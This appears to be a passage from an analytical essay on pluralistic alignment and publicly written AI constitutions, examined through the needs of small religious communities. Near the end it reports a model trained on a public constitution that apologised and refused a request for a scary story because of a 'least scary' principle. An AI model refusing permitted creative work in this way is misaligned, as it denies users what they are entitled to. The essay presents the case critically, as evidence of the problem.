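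The problem is worse for small groups, because estimating an exchange rate requires asking about saving ten, a hundred or a thousand people of each kind. Saving a thousand Brazilians from terminal illness implies nothing unusual about Brazil, but saving 500 members of an order of 600 implies that a catastrophe has struck it. The malaria objection then applies in full, since a model could rank the outcome low because of what it implies about the order, rather than because it values the members less. A study could avoid this by asking about two individual patients matched in age, health and dependants, describing how each one lives in words the patients would accept, and checking whether the model chooses to toss a coin between them.

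## Pluralistic alignment methods

Tossing a coin can be a fair way to choose between two patients with equal claims to a kidney, but it is no way to advise someone about their life. For advice, developers need models that can express more than one view of how to live. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build them. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims:

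- Overton pluralism means answering with the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a reference group gives it.

One model may not be able to do all of this at once. For example, a model that lists every view in every answer does not express each view as often as the public does.

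### One question, three kinds of answer

If a believer asked whether to accept a university place, an Overton pluralistic model would give the case for going, for staying, and perhaps for asking the university to hold the place. This is close to answer B. Overton pluralism is also the most direct remedy for omissive bias, because a Muslim house buyer would hear about interest-free arrangements without having to ask.

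"Reasonable" is difficult to define. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. An order of 600 nuns is too small to meet the second condition, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence for a life of silence. If a developer applied this definition by setting a minimum level of public support, the nuns' view would be left out, and the omission would be harder to notice because the answer would look complete. Setting the minimum too low would create false balance by presenting baseless claims as one side of an open debate. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. That would help with factual disputes, but a young nun would gain little from learning that 0.001 percent of people share her idea of a good life.

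With a steerable model, the believer could ask for advice that starts from their church's priorities. The model could then help them plan a life in the community on their own terms, where an unsteered one might refuse or try to overrule them. But an instruction to answer as an Amish woman could produce a caricature built from clichés in the training text, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels hide the differences among the people they describe. Steering also doesn't help a believer who doesn't think to ask for it, or a former monk whose job application a model is screening.

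Under distributional pluralism, a model would give answer B to one user in ten if 10 percent of the public favoured it, far better than the one in 700 that ordinary tuning produced in the earlier worked example. But in a country of 60 million, the 600 nuns' answer would still appear only once in 100,000 replies, and the person who got it would probably not be a nun. Distributional pluralism is better suited to predicting what a population thinks, as when a researcher tries out a survey before paying for it. Ordinary post-training seems to make models worse at this. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' survey answers and real ones, where 0 is a perfect match. For Llama 2 13B and Japanese respondents, the distance rose from 0.40 before post-training to 0.55 after it.

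### Models that speak for communities

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that pursues all three aims. Its developers trained six copies of a small language model, Mistral 7B, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news and social media. When a user asks a question, each of these community models writes a comment on it. A larger model, such as ChatGPT, then uses the comments in one of three ways:

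- For an Overton answer, it summarises all the comments in a single reply.
- For a steered answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and writes a reply based on it.
- For a distributional answer, it calculates how likely it would be to give each possible answer after reading each comment. The system then averages the results, weighting each community by its share of the population.

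The Overton answers covered, on average, 68.5 percent more values than the comparison methods did. But with ChatGPT as the larger model, they reflected only 29 percent of the values in a reference list for each situation. Adding community models for the cultures of different continents raised this to 38 percent.

Steering worked best where the system had a suitable community model. The researchers asked it to predict the most common survey answer in various American groups. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 45.7 to 54.0 percent for supporters of political parties, but only from 54.6 to 55.9 percent for religious groups, as one would expect since the six community models were trained on political text.

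The system's main advantage for small communities is that a developer can add a community model without retraining the large one. When the researchers added a model of African cultures, the system's answers moved closer to survey responses from Nigeria and Kenya and matched those from other countries as well as before. Someone could do the same for a monastic order. But an order that publishes little gives a developer little to train on, and text by outsiders would produce a model of what outsiders think monks are like. Even a good community model might not affect an answer, because only about half of the community models' comments were reflected at all in the final answers.

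*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give wide-ranging answers without the community models or the summariser. This should take less compute to run, but it leaves no separate component that a community could inspect, correct or replace.

### Steering by values instead of labels

A user can avoid some stereotypes by telling the model what they value and not which group they belong to. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, tested a method for this:

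1. The user gives a target between 0 and 1 for each of several values. For moral questions, these were care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.
2. For each value, the model reads a definition and five similar questions with answers that already have scores.
3. The model explains how far each candidate answer expresses the value, and then scores it.
4. A formula picks the answer whose scores are closest to the user's targets.

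Suppose the believer sets targets of 0.9 for loyalty and 0.4 for liberty. If answer A scores 0.2 for loyalty and 0.9 for liberty, its distance from the target is √(0.7² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.86. If answer B scores 0.7 for both, its distance is √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36, so the system picks B. Because the model never has to judge which answer is better, its own preferences have less influence.

The results were modest. With Llama 3.3 70B, the method picked the right answer to moral questions 58.9 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for simply describing the targets in the prompt and about 50 percent for guessing. On a second dataset, which concerned qualities such as helpfulness and length, the method scored 68.4 percent and the prompt description 57.2 percent. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that a person who carefully states their moral priorities would still often get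 the wrong answer.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has been steered successfully. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow an organisation's own decision policy. In one domain, models were about equally accurate even though some followed the policy much more closely than others. A model could therefore approve the right foster homes without following the agency's policy, then misjudge the first unusual household that applies.

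### A reward model for each person

A personal reward model could serve people who belong to no community that anyone would build a model for. It learns from one user's choices between replies and scores new replies for that user alone. The system can then write several replies and show the one with the highest score.

Developers can also combine such models when a decision affects many people. Sorensen and colleagues describe a jury in which each member has a reward model, and a voting or welfare rule turns the jurors' scores into one decision. The jury does not have to mirror the population, so a forum could give extra seats to the people who are harassed most there. Existing toxicity filters tend to flag "throw shade" as abuse, and a jury with several drag performers would be less likely to do so.

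Personal models are hard to train because few people will make the hundreds of comparisons required. Developers can fill the gaps by grouping users by nationality or another characteristic, but this brings back the labels that personal models were meant to avoid. They can also look for a few underlying patterns in everyone's choices and treat each user as a mixture of them. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) caution that a pattern may predict choices well without corresponding to any real value or community. They also treat personalisation as related to pluralistic alignment but distinct from it, since a system can learn one user's tastes perfectly and still misrepresent everyone else.

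### Training on how whole populations answer

In one American survey, 53.8 percent of people called spending on education a top priority for the federal government, 34.0 percent important but not a top priority, and 8.2 percent a lower priority, while 3.9 percent opposed it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the most popular answer would teach a model to say "top priority" every time. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) instead used the percentages as the training target, so the model did best when its own probabilities matched them.

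Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B this way on part of a set of 1,506 survey questions. On questions it had not seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Training on a single topic also improved the match on almost every other topic. The gains were largest when the two topics were related, such as when the model was trained on politics and tested on trust in institutions. A developer might therefore not need a survey on every subject users could raise.

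The training also made the model worse at a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo trained another version on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people respond to prompts such as "name something people read". That version improved on the knowledge test, but it left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. The model is tiny by current standards, with one billion parameters, and larger ones may be less fragile. Still, the experiment shows that a developer has to recheck the whole model after such training, not just its opinions.

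A model can also match a group's distribution of answers closely while leaving out a minority's answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70 percent of a group choose one answer, 20 percent another and 10 percent a third. A model that gives these answers 70, 30 and 0 percent of the time misplaces only 10 percentage points, but it never gives the third answer.

### Answers that raters never see

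All these methods learn from people's choices among the options they are given, so they can miss preferences that none of the options reflects. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) illustrates this with someone who has to pick between an apple and a banana and so cannot reveal that they wanted a mamey, a tropical fruit. It also gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, raters who wanted a religious reply will pick the secular one they dislike least, and the data will show no demand for religious replies.

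Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests with four replies to each. The researchers chose three of the replies to differ in values, such as traditional against secular, or security against self-expression. The fourth was an ordinary reply from Llama. People's choices varied widely in every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, their replies were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. Only 15 percent of sets of four replies sampled in the usual way included a traditional one. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help.

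A simple change to the prompt, asking one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", did make the replies more varied. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a reply that emphasised security rose from 30 to 53 percent. The researchers then had GPT-4o simulate raters who always preferred one kind of value, and trained models on its choices. When it chose among ordinary candidate replies, even ones from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the preferred value better than the originals only about half the time, which is no better than chance. When it chose among the deliberately varied replies, they did so about 70 to 90 percent of the time. So the models could already express these values but rarely did so unprompted.

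Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Each conversation began with three varied replies and one ordinary one. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44 percent include the rater's explanation of their choice. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see where raters disagree. The typical rater made 67 comparisons, while the figure was 19 in PRISM, an earlier dataset that also aimed for diversity. This makes the data more useful for building personal reward models.

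The dataset will probably help religious people in general more than members of a small religious order. A model can only vary its replies in ways it has learned, so its "traditional" reply to a grieving person may suit a Methodist but mean nothing to a Carmelite nun. Developers could ask members of small communities to write some of the candidate replies.

### Whose ratings count, and how

Once developers have good candidate replies, they still have to choose raters, give them a scale and decide how to handle disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied all three. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings.

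Raters disagreed on the same reply about 85 percent of the time, and some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated the replies as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 percent higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five methods to handle disagreement. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the untrained models, so a larger fall is better.

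| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did, probably because majority voting discards the warnings of the few people who noticed a problem. Having more data to train on is a less likely explanation, since averaging also leaves only one rating per reply and did almost as well as keeping every rating. Using a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22 percent more than asking a yes-or-no question did.

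Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, saw a similar benefit when they trained a model on Indonesian value questions, each answered by five citizens. Training on all five answers instead of only the majority answer raised accuracy from 65.1 to 68.9 percent.

Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make models safer. Their toxicity results support this, but their comparison of rater groups would give a developer who cared only about the scores a reason to stop using some groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on White or liberal raters' judgments scored slightly higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black or conservative raters' judgments.

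Models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness, but this may only mean that GPT-4o mini, the model that scored them, looks for something different from what those participants looked for. Black participants had found more emotional awareness than White participants did in the same replies. The researchers found 85 percent agreement between GPT-4o mini's scores and experts' judgments, but that does not show that it shares each group's standards.

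The experiment also showed a trade-off between goals. Training on toxicity ratings alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, while adding emotional awareness ratings shrank that reduction to 0.159 and did not improve emotional awareness measurably more than toxicity ratings alone did. All the prompts concerned gender, and the raters included too few conservatives, older people and gender minorities to represent them well, let alone members of small religious communities.

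### A gap in the research

Wu and Bodhwani's survey shows that little of this research has looked at the views of particular groups. Of the 70 works they reviewed, all public by 14 October 2026, only 29 stated a pluralistic aim and measured success against real people's judgments. The table counts these 29 by aim and by whose judgments they used, and some appear more than once.

| Aim | General population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
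| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Under the survey's rules, no study has tested whether an Overton answer includes the views that people in a particular country or subgroup find reasonable. *Modular Pluralism* counts towards the steerable and distributional rows but not the Overton row, presumably because it compared its answers with a list of values rather than the views of a defined group. The rules were strict, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that an empty cell does not prove that nobody has studied the question.

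This gap matters a great deal for people with unusual ways of life. An Overton answer could show a small minority's view to everyone who asks the question, whereas steering shows it only to users who request it, and distributional pluralism shows it to very few. But a test against the general population might count that view as too rare to include. Wu and Bodhwani propose asking several well-sampled groups to suggest views on the same question and mark which ones they find defensible. A national survey of a few thousand people would probably include no member of a religious order of 600, but a researcher who visited its convents could interview a third of the members.

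The survey also warns against mistaking a change in a model's answers for faithful steering. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its advice substantially for autistic users, but not in a way that was faithful to what autistic people want. A good test includes questions on which the group agrees with everyone else, to catch models that caricature the group by inventing differences.

### Whether tailoring isolates people

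If everyone gets a model that shares their outlook, they may stop encountering any other. This is a serious worry for members of closed communities, where a chatbot may be one of the few places a young person can find out what leaving would involve. A chatbot that gave only the community's views would take that away. Personal reward models could make this worse, because if people tend to pick replies that agree with them, the model will learn to agree.

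A uniform model also isolates people, by giving everyone the same outlook, but that only shows that the current default is bad. A stronger defence of tailoring rests on who sets the perspective and whether the user knows about it. An adult who asks for their church's view can also ask for another one, and OpenAI's rule against guessing which perspective a user would like to hear protects that choice. If the default were an Overton answer, the user would also see the alternatives before choosing. Steering should change how much weight a reply gives to each consideration without hiding facts. For example, a believer who asks for religious advice should still learn that the university will hold the place for a year.

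These safeguards fail when someone other than the user sets the perspective, as when elders configure a chatbot for their whole community, or when a system infers it from the user's past choices without telling them. Wu and Bodhwani recommend studying people as they use such systems to see whether they can discover other views and correct a model's mistaken assumptions about them, which comparing survey answers cannot show.

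### Whether pluralism lets cruelty through

A method that can express any community's values can also express cruel ones. Distributional pluralism would repeat a common prejudice as often as the public does, and *Modular Pluralism* acknowledges that a hateful group could train its own community model. Steering can also push a model well past its usual limits. In Samway and colleagues' tests, a standing instruction to defend government authority was enough to make Gemma 3 27B strongly endorse limits on human rights.

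Sorensen and colleagues accept that some perspectives should be off limits and want models that people can steer "within an acceptable range". Developers can evidently build such limits, since Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the same instruction. But a model with limits that are too tight wouldn't speak from any strict religious viewpoint, which is another way of refusing to engage.

Harm to identifiable people is a better guide to where the limit should be than popularity. A limit based on harm would let a model help three partners write their wills but stop it from coaching a group that encourages self-starvation. A limit based on popularity would exclude the 600 nuns and admit a prejudice that 40 percent of the public shares. The limit should also hold whatever perspective the model has adopted. A frightened fifteen-year-old whose parents have arranged her marriage needs the same help from a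 chatbot that speaks for her family's tradition as from any other.

A rule against harm won't always settle which side a model should take. Deaf adults and hearing specialists, for example, disagree about how much a deaf child loses without an implant. The best answer a chatbot could give parents is probably an Overton answer, which gives both accounts in words each side would accept.

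## Constitutions written with the public

Developers' staff write most of the rules about which perspectives a model may adopt and where the limits are. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that promotes public input into AI, gave about 1,000 Americans a share in this work. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe how they collected people's principles, turned them into a constitution and trained a model on it. They believe they were the first to fine-tune a language model on principles gathered from the public in this way.

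### How 1,000 Americans wrote a constitution

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot studies without this filter had drawn a lot of spam. The filter was sensible, but it would have excluded nearly all the Amish and probably most enclosed nuns.

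Participants used Polis, an online tool for finding where a large group agrees. Each person saw short statements about how an AI should behave and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes, they could add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed or rewrote any that were repetitive, meaningless, hateful or irrelevant, leaving 275 statements.

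Polis also sorts participants into opinion groups. It places them on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that people who vote alike are close together, and a clustering program divides the map into groups. In this case it found two. Huang and colleagues used these groups to decide which statements to keep, rather than simply keeping those with the most votes.

#### Multiplying instead of adding

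They ranked statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the rates of agreement in the different opinion groups:

consensus = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × …

Suppose one opinion group contains 90 percent of participants and the other 10 percent. Statement X is that the AI should talk people out of joining strict religious communities. Statement Y is that it should help them decide for themselves.

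| Statement | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Pooled support | Group-aware consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 95% | 10% | 0.865 | 0.095 |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |

Pooled support for X is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865, so X wins an ordinary vote easily. Multiplying the two groups' rates gives 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 for X and 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 for Y, so Y wins. The product does not depend on the groups' sizes, so Y would still win if the small group were 1 percent of participants, provided that Polis still recognised it as a group.

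A developer still has to choose a cutoff score. Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then selected public statements from the highest score down until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cutoff at 0.723. If two groups support a statement equally, it needs about 85 percent support in each to pass, so neither X nor Y would have made it into the constitution.

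The measure therefore gives each group a veto. A majority can't adopt a principle that a recognised minority strongly opposes, but it can also block a principle that the minority wants. Suppose a third statement, that the AI should help members of strict communities live by their own rules, won the support of everyone in the small group and 20 percent of the large one. It would score 0.20 and fail. With no principle on the subject, the model would rely on what it had learned from its training text and worked examples, and would probably produce answer A in the case of the believer with the university place.

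#### What the public chose

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing replies. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its concepts overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution.

Several of the principles would help people with unusual lives. The public wanted replies that are "least likely to judge and condemn users", respect human autonomy, acknowledge more than one correct answer, and encourage acceptance of people of different religions, races and sexual orientations. These principles are good reasons to prefer answer B, which treats staying in the community as a serious option.

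Other principles could count against the same people. One favours the response that "least promotes extreme beliefs", and a model might well classify a lifelong vow of silence as extreme. Another favours the response that is "most acceptable", without specifying to whom.

The public also left out some explicit protections. Two of the researchers' opening statements were that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives and that it should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Neither made it into the final text, probably because at least one opinion group was lukewarm. Anthropic's constitution had four principles against offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, and the public's had none.

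Huang and colleagues see the low level of disagreement as a sign that public participation could cross partisan divides. But people can easily agree that an AI should be respectful, honest and friendly. Those who prefer different answers from it could all vote for respect and still disagree about which answer is respectful. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and they also found that the two opinion groups split over more specific statements, such as whether personal responsibility and individual liberty should come before collective welfare. Group-aware consensus filters out statements that split the groups, so it tends to leave out disputes about how to live.

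### What the public's principles changed

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on the company's own, keeping everything else the same. The two models did almost equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless.

They differed more on BBQ, a test of social bias with questions that the given text cannot answer. For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man, followed by a question about which one is forgetful. A model shows bias if it picks the old man instead of answering that the text doesn't say. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, perhaps because the public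 had written a principle on being understanding and accessible to people with disabilities, while Anthropic's text had none.

This result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of how a model would treat people who live unusual lives. BBQ tests for familiar stereotypes in questions with a correct answer, and someone deciding whether to enter a convent is asking a different kind of question. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could not show how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

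A model trained on principles people voted for doesn't necessarily answer as they would. In a test of political opinions, the public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans than the other model, across the range from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the public's wish for objectivity.

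One reply shows how a harmless-sounding principle can override someone's choice. When the researchers asked for "a very scary story about death", the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The public model apologised and refused, because people had voted for a principle favouring the response that is "least scary". Presumably few of them meant to stop horror fans from reading horror stories. A rule that nearly everyone accepts can still deny people with unusual tastes what they want, and nobody in the process was responsible for identifying those people.

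Participants wrote and voted on the statements. The researchers chose the opening examples, moderated the submissions, set the cutoff and wrote the final wording, and they left the model to settle conflicts between principles. Anthropic then chose to keep its own constitution for its products, though it added a principle on disability rights from the project when it released Claude 3 in 2024. CIP had hoped that developers would build such processes into their main models.

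### People whom a sample misses

Group-aware consensus can protect only people who take part. Suppose a community makes up one person in a thousand of the population. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 people includes none of its members is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

The community is absent from about 37 percent of such samples. On average a sample contains one member, and only about 8 percent of samples contain three or more. A far smaller group, such as an order of 600 nuns in a country of 60 million, would have a member in about one sample in a hundred.

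If a member does take part, the clustering program will put her in the large opinion group that votes most like her, rather than in a group of her own. If that group has 500 members, her vote changes its rate of agreement by 0.2 percentage points. Anthropic and CIP's sample probably included some people from communities as small as hers, but their disagreement would have had almost no effect on the result.

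Polis may miss even a larger community, because it groups people by how they vote on the statements in front of them. Members of a strict church might vote like everyone else on whether an AI should be honest and friendly. They would form a separate group only if enough statements touched on what sets them apart. Someone has to propose those statements, which is unlikely if few members take part. Huang and colleagues also did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone. This was a reasonable choice, but it means their analysis does not show whether any particular minority accepted the constitution.

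A developer could recruit extra people from small communities, which survey researchers call oversampling. A random sample would need about 30,000 people to include 30 members of a community that makes up one in a thousand of the population, but a researcher who contacted the community directly would need to recruit only those 30. The developer could then treat them as a separate group, however they voted on other matters.

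Someone would have to choose the communities, and multiplying their agreement rates makes the test stricter as the number of groups grows. If 90 percent of each of 20 groups agreed with a statement, its score would be 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The developer could lower the cutoff, take an average that adjusts for the number of groups, or judge each statement by the group that agrees with it least, much as max-min training does with rewards. But each group could still veto protections for the others. For example, people who despise a sect could block a principle that the AI should treat the sect's members fairly. Oversampling therefore works best alongside a few rights that don't depend on a vote.

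### Asking communities directly

Researchers can also hold separate discussions with people who would be outvoted in a national sample. In the STELA study, published in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind held several discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. Participants discussed the outputs of language models, and talking about specific outputs can bring out norms that people would not think to write down. For example, a nun with no opinion on what an AI's principles should be could probably explain at once what was wrong with a reply that treated her vows as a symptom of depression.

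Discussions take far more time per person than votes, so a developer can hold them with only a few communities. Members who disagree with their group may also be unwilling to say so in front of it. The developer still decides what to do with what it hears.

CIP has tried giving communities more control. Its *Community Models* describes a free, open-source system that lets any group write a constitution using Polis and group-aware consensus. The system uses an existing model without retraining it. When a user asks a question, the model analyses it in light of the group's constitution, drafts a reply, checks the draft against the group's principles and revises it.

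One of the groups was the Second Life Project, for people returning to society after long prison sentences. Its members knew that therapists employed by parole departments can tell parole agents what they hear, and that standard advice can put former prisoners at risk. In their constitution, they ask the AI to always recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer. Most people would probably think it responsible to advise someone on parole to speak frankly to their therapist or parole officer, so a majority vote could easily have endorsed the harmful advice. CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed the need for this rule too.

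The other two groups CIP describes were Sri Lankan journalists and Nigerian digital influencers. All three groups finished their constitutions and got working models, but members often made little use of the models. CIP's explanation is that a person who wants help with a private matter can already tell an ordinary chatbot what they need. It concludes that collective rules are more useful when an institution uses a model on people who can't change the model's instructions, such as patients in a hospital or defendants in a court. A former monk is in the same position when a model screens his job application.

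But an institution's members may be as varied as a country's. If a school district of 50,000 families writes a constitution for its AI tutors, ten families from a small sect are again a tiny minority. If the sect writes its own constitution, a daughter who wants to leave may be the only one. Group-aware consensus would help her only if enough members who shared her view took part and showed it in their votes. Former members, who know most about leaving, might not be invited.

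### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI has asked members of the public to judge replies rather than write principles. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their views in their native language. Each person considered 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably want different things from a model, ranked four possible replies to each, and gave their reasons.

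The company then asked a model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about how freely a model should speak, including on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

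The 80 percent figure calls for caution because it compares people with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. The figure is also an average. If 2 percent of participants agreed with the ranking only half the time, because the Spec was wrong about their lives, the average could still be 80 percent.

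OpenAI's researchers used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the Spec's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' reasons supported them. The researcher noticed some preferences that the automated method missed, such as how people would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

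Participants had no vote on the proposals. Company reviewers adopted some to clarify or change existing principles, and postponed or rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality. They considered risks that people ranking individual replies would not see, such as whether a more permissive rule might allow targeted political persuasion on a huge scale. Such risks are a good reason not to treat a survey as binding. But OpenAI also said that it was less likely to accept public proposals for higher-ranking rules, so the public has least influence over the rules that operators and users cannot override.

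The project also looked for preferences "shared across the crowd". This makes sense for choosing a single default, but it means a view held by one participant in a thousand would not lead to a proposal, however good the reasons for it. OpenAI recognises that no single default will satisfy everyone, and says future work could define several defaults that reflect different value systems. A small community would benefit from that only if it could get its own default, or at least veto descriptions of itself in other groups' defaults.

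### Learning principles from people's reasons

A developer could also collect principles from what people have already written. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Grounded Constitutional AI, which combines people's reasons for preferring one reply to another with their general statements about how AI should behave.

One example shows why raters' reasons matter. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the AI asks the user to rephrase in English. In a longer reply, it admits that it doesn't recognise the two words and asks what they mean. A rater chose the longer reply because the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive, but someone who saw only the choice might conclude that people want more detail.

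In Grounded Constitutional AI, a language model rewrites raters' reasons and people's general statements as short principles. A program groups similar principles, and the language model summarises each group. For the general statements, the researchers used a clustering method designed to keep minority concerns represented, and allowed clusters as small as three statements. They then picked ten summaries, five from the reasons and five from the general statements.

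Much of the minority protection is lost at this last step. The researchers chose general principles by how similar the statements in each cluster were, as a rough substitute for consensus. A point made by three people in nearly the same words could therefore be chosen over one made by a hundred people in different words. A list of five general principles will also leave out most minority concerns, however well the clusters reflect them. Under the resulting constitution, replies should be friendly, factual and impartial, and nothing in it is specific to any way of life.

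When 51 people compared this constitution with one derived from raters' choices alone, 41 personally preferred this one. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and had no clear preference between the two sets. Bell and colleagues conclude that people should judge constitutions as a whole. They then trained a small model on each constitution. Given 100 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model trained on their constitution made harmful or violent suggestions 11 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the other. Yet the two models had nearly identical scores on BBQ, a bias benchmark.

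That last result suggests that better-liked principles do not automatically reduce bias. The improvement in Anthropic's model in the 2023 experiment may have come from particular principles, such as the one on disability, rather than from public participation itself. The experiments used different models and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Bell and colleagues call the constitution their method produces a candidate rather than a publicly approved document, because the people who supplied the material never saw the finished principles. They want those affected to discuss and ratify it before a developer uses it, but they have not yet worked out a fair way to do this. If ratification meant a simple majority vote, small communities would face the same problem again.

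### What the companies' documents ask of models

The 2023 experiment suited a constitution made of short, separate instructions, because people could vote on them one by one. Anthropic's old format included instructions such as choosing the least racist or sexist response (Fortune, 2026). The company replaced this format in January 2026 because it wants models to understand the reasons for its principles and apply them in new situations (Anthropic, *Claude's new constitution*). A long document of connected reasons may guide a model better when it encounters an unfamiliar way of life, but it is much harder for 1,000 people to write by voting.

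Askell and colleagues call the new constitution the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude. Under it, Claude should help people on their own terms and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking about it, Claude should generally lean towards that person's autonomy. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a passage expressing the hope that many people across ethical traditions will find Claude's conduct "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy". That standard is good for large traditions but helps a small sect less, since many people across many traditions might find it sensible to tell a member to leave.

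The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec gives more specific guidance on the believer's question. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice on helping a friend, and it supports answer B. It also allows the model to mention the facts about earnings in answer A, as long as it does not use them to settle the matter.

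The two companies try to get this behaviour in different ways. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as principles and rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model follows a rule. If a model tells a believer that they will surely regret staying, a critic can point to the passage it violates. A model with good character might cope better with cases the rules don't cover, but its idea of good character comes partly from the same training that may have led it to favour answer A.

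Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI removed sections asking the model to love humanity and be curious, which the company regarded as guidance on style. But curiosity also affects what a model says to someone whose way of life it knows little about. A curious model would ask the former monk what he did for six years. Mowshowitz also argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do little to show what the model should do in a hard case.

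Autonomy principles mainly protect the person using the model. They do nothing for a job applicant whose outcome depends on an employer's instructions. Care is the value in the Spec that comes closest to covering him. According to Newsroom America, it includes considering the situation of anyone the model's work affects and respecting social and professional norms. But professional norms in recruitment may be why six years in a monastery look like an employment gap.

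Both companies also have their own interests. In the version of the Model Spec before the 2026 revision, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its three main goals. This is a normal business concern, but defending an unpopular group can damage a company's reputation, and a company under pressure may find it easier to follow public opinion.

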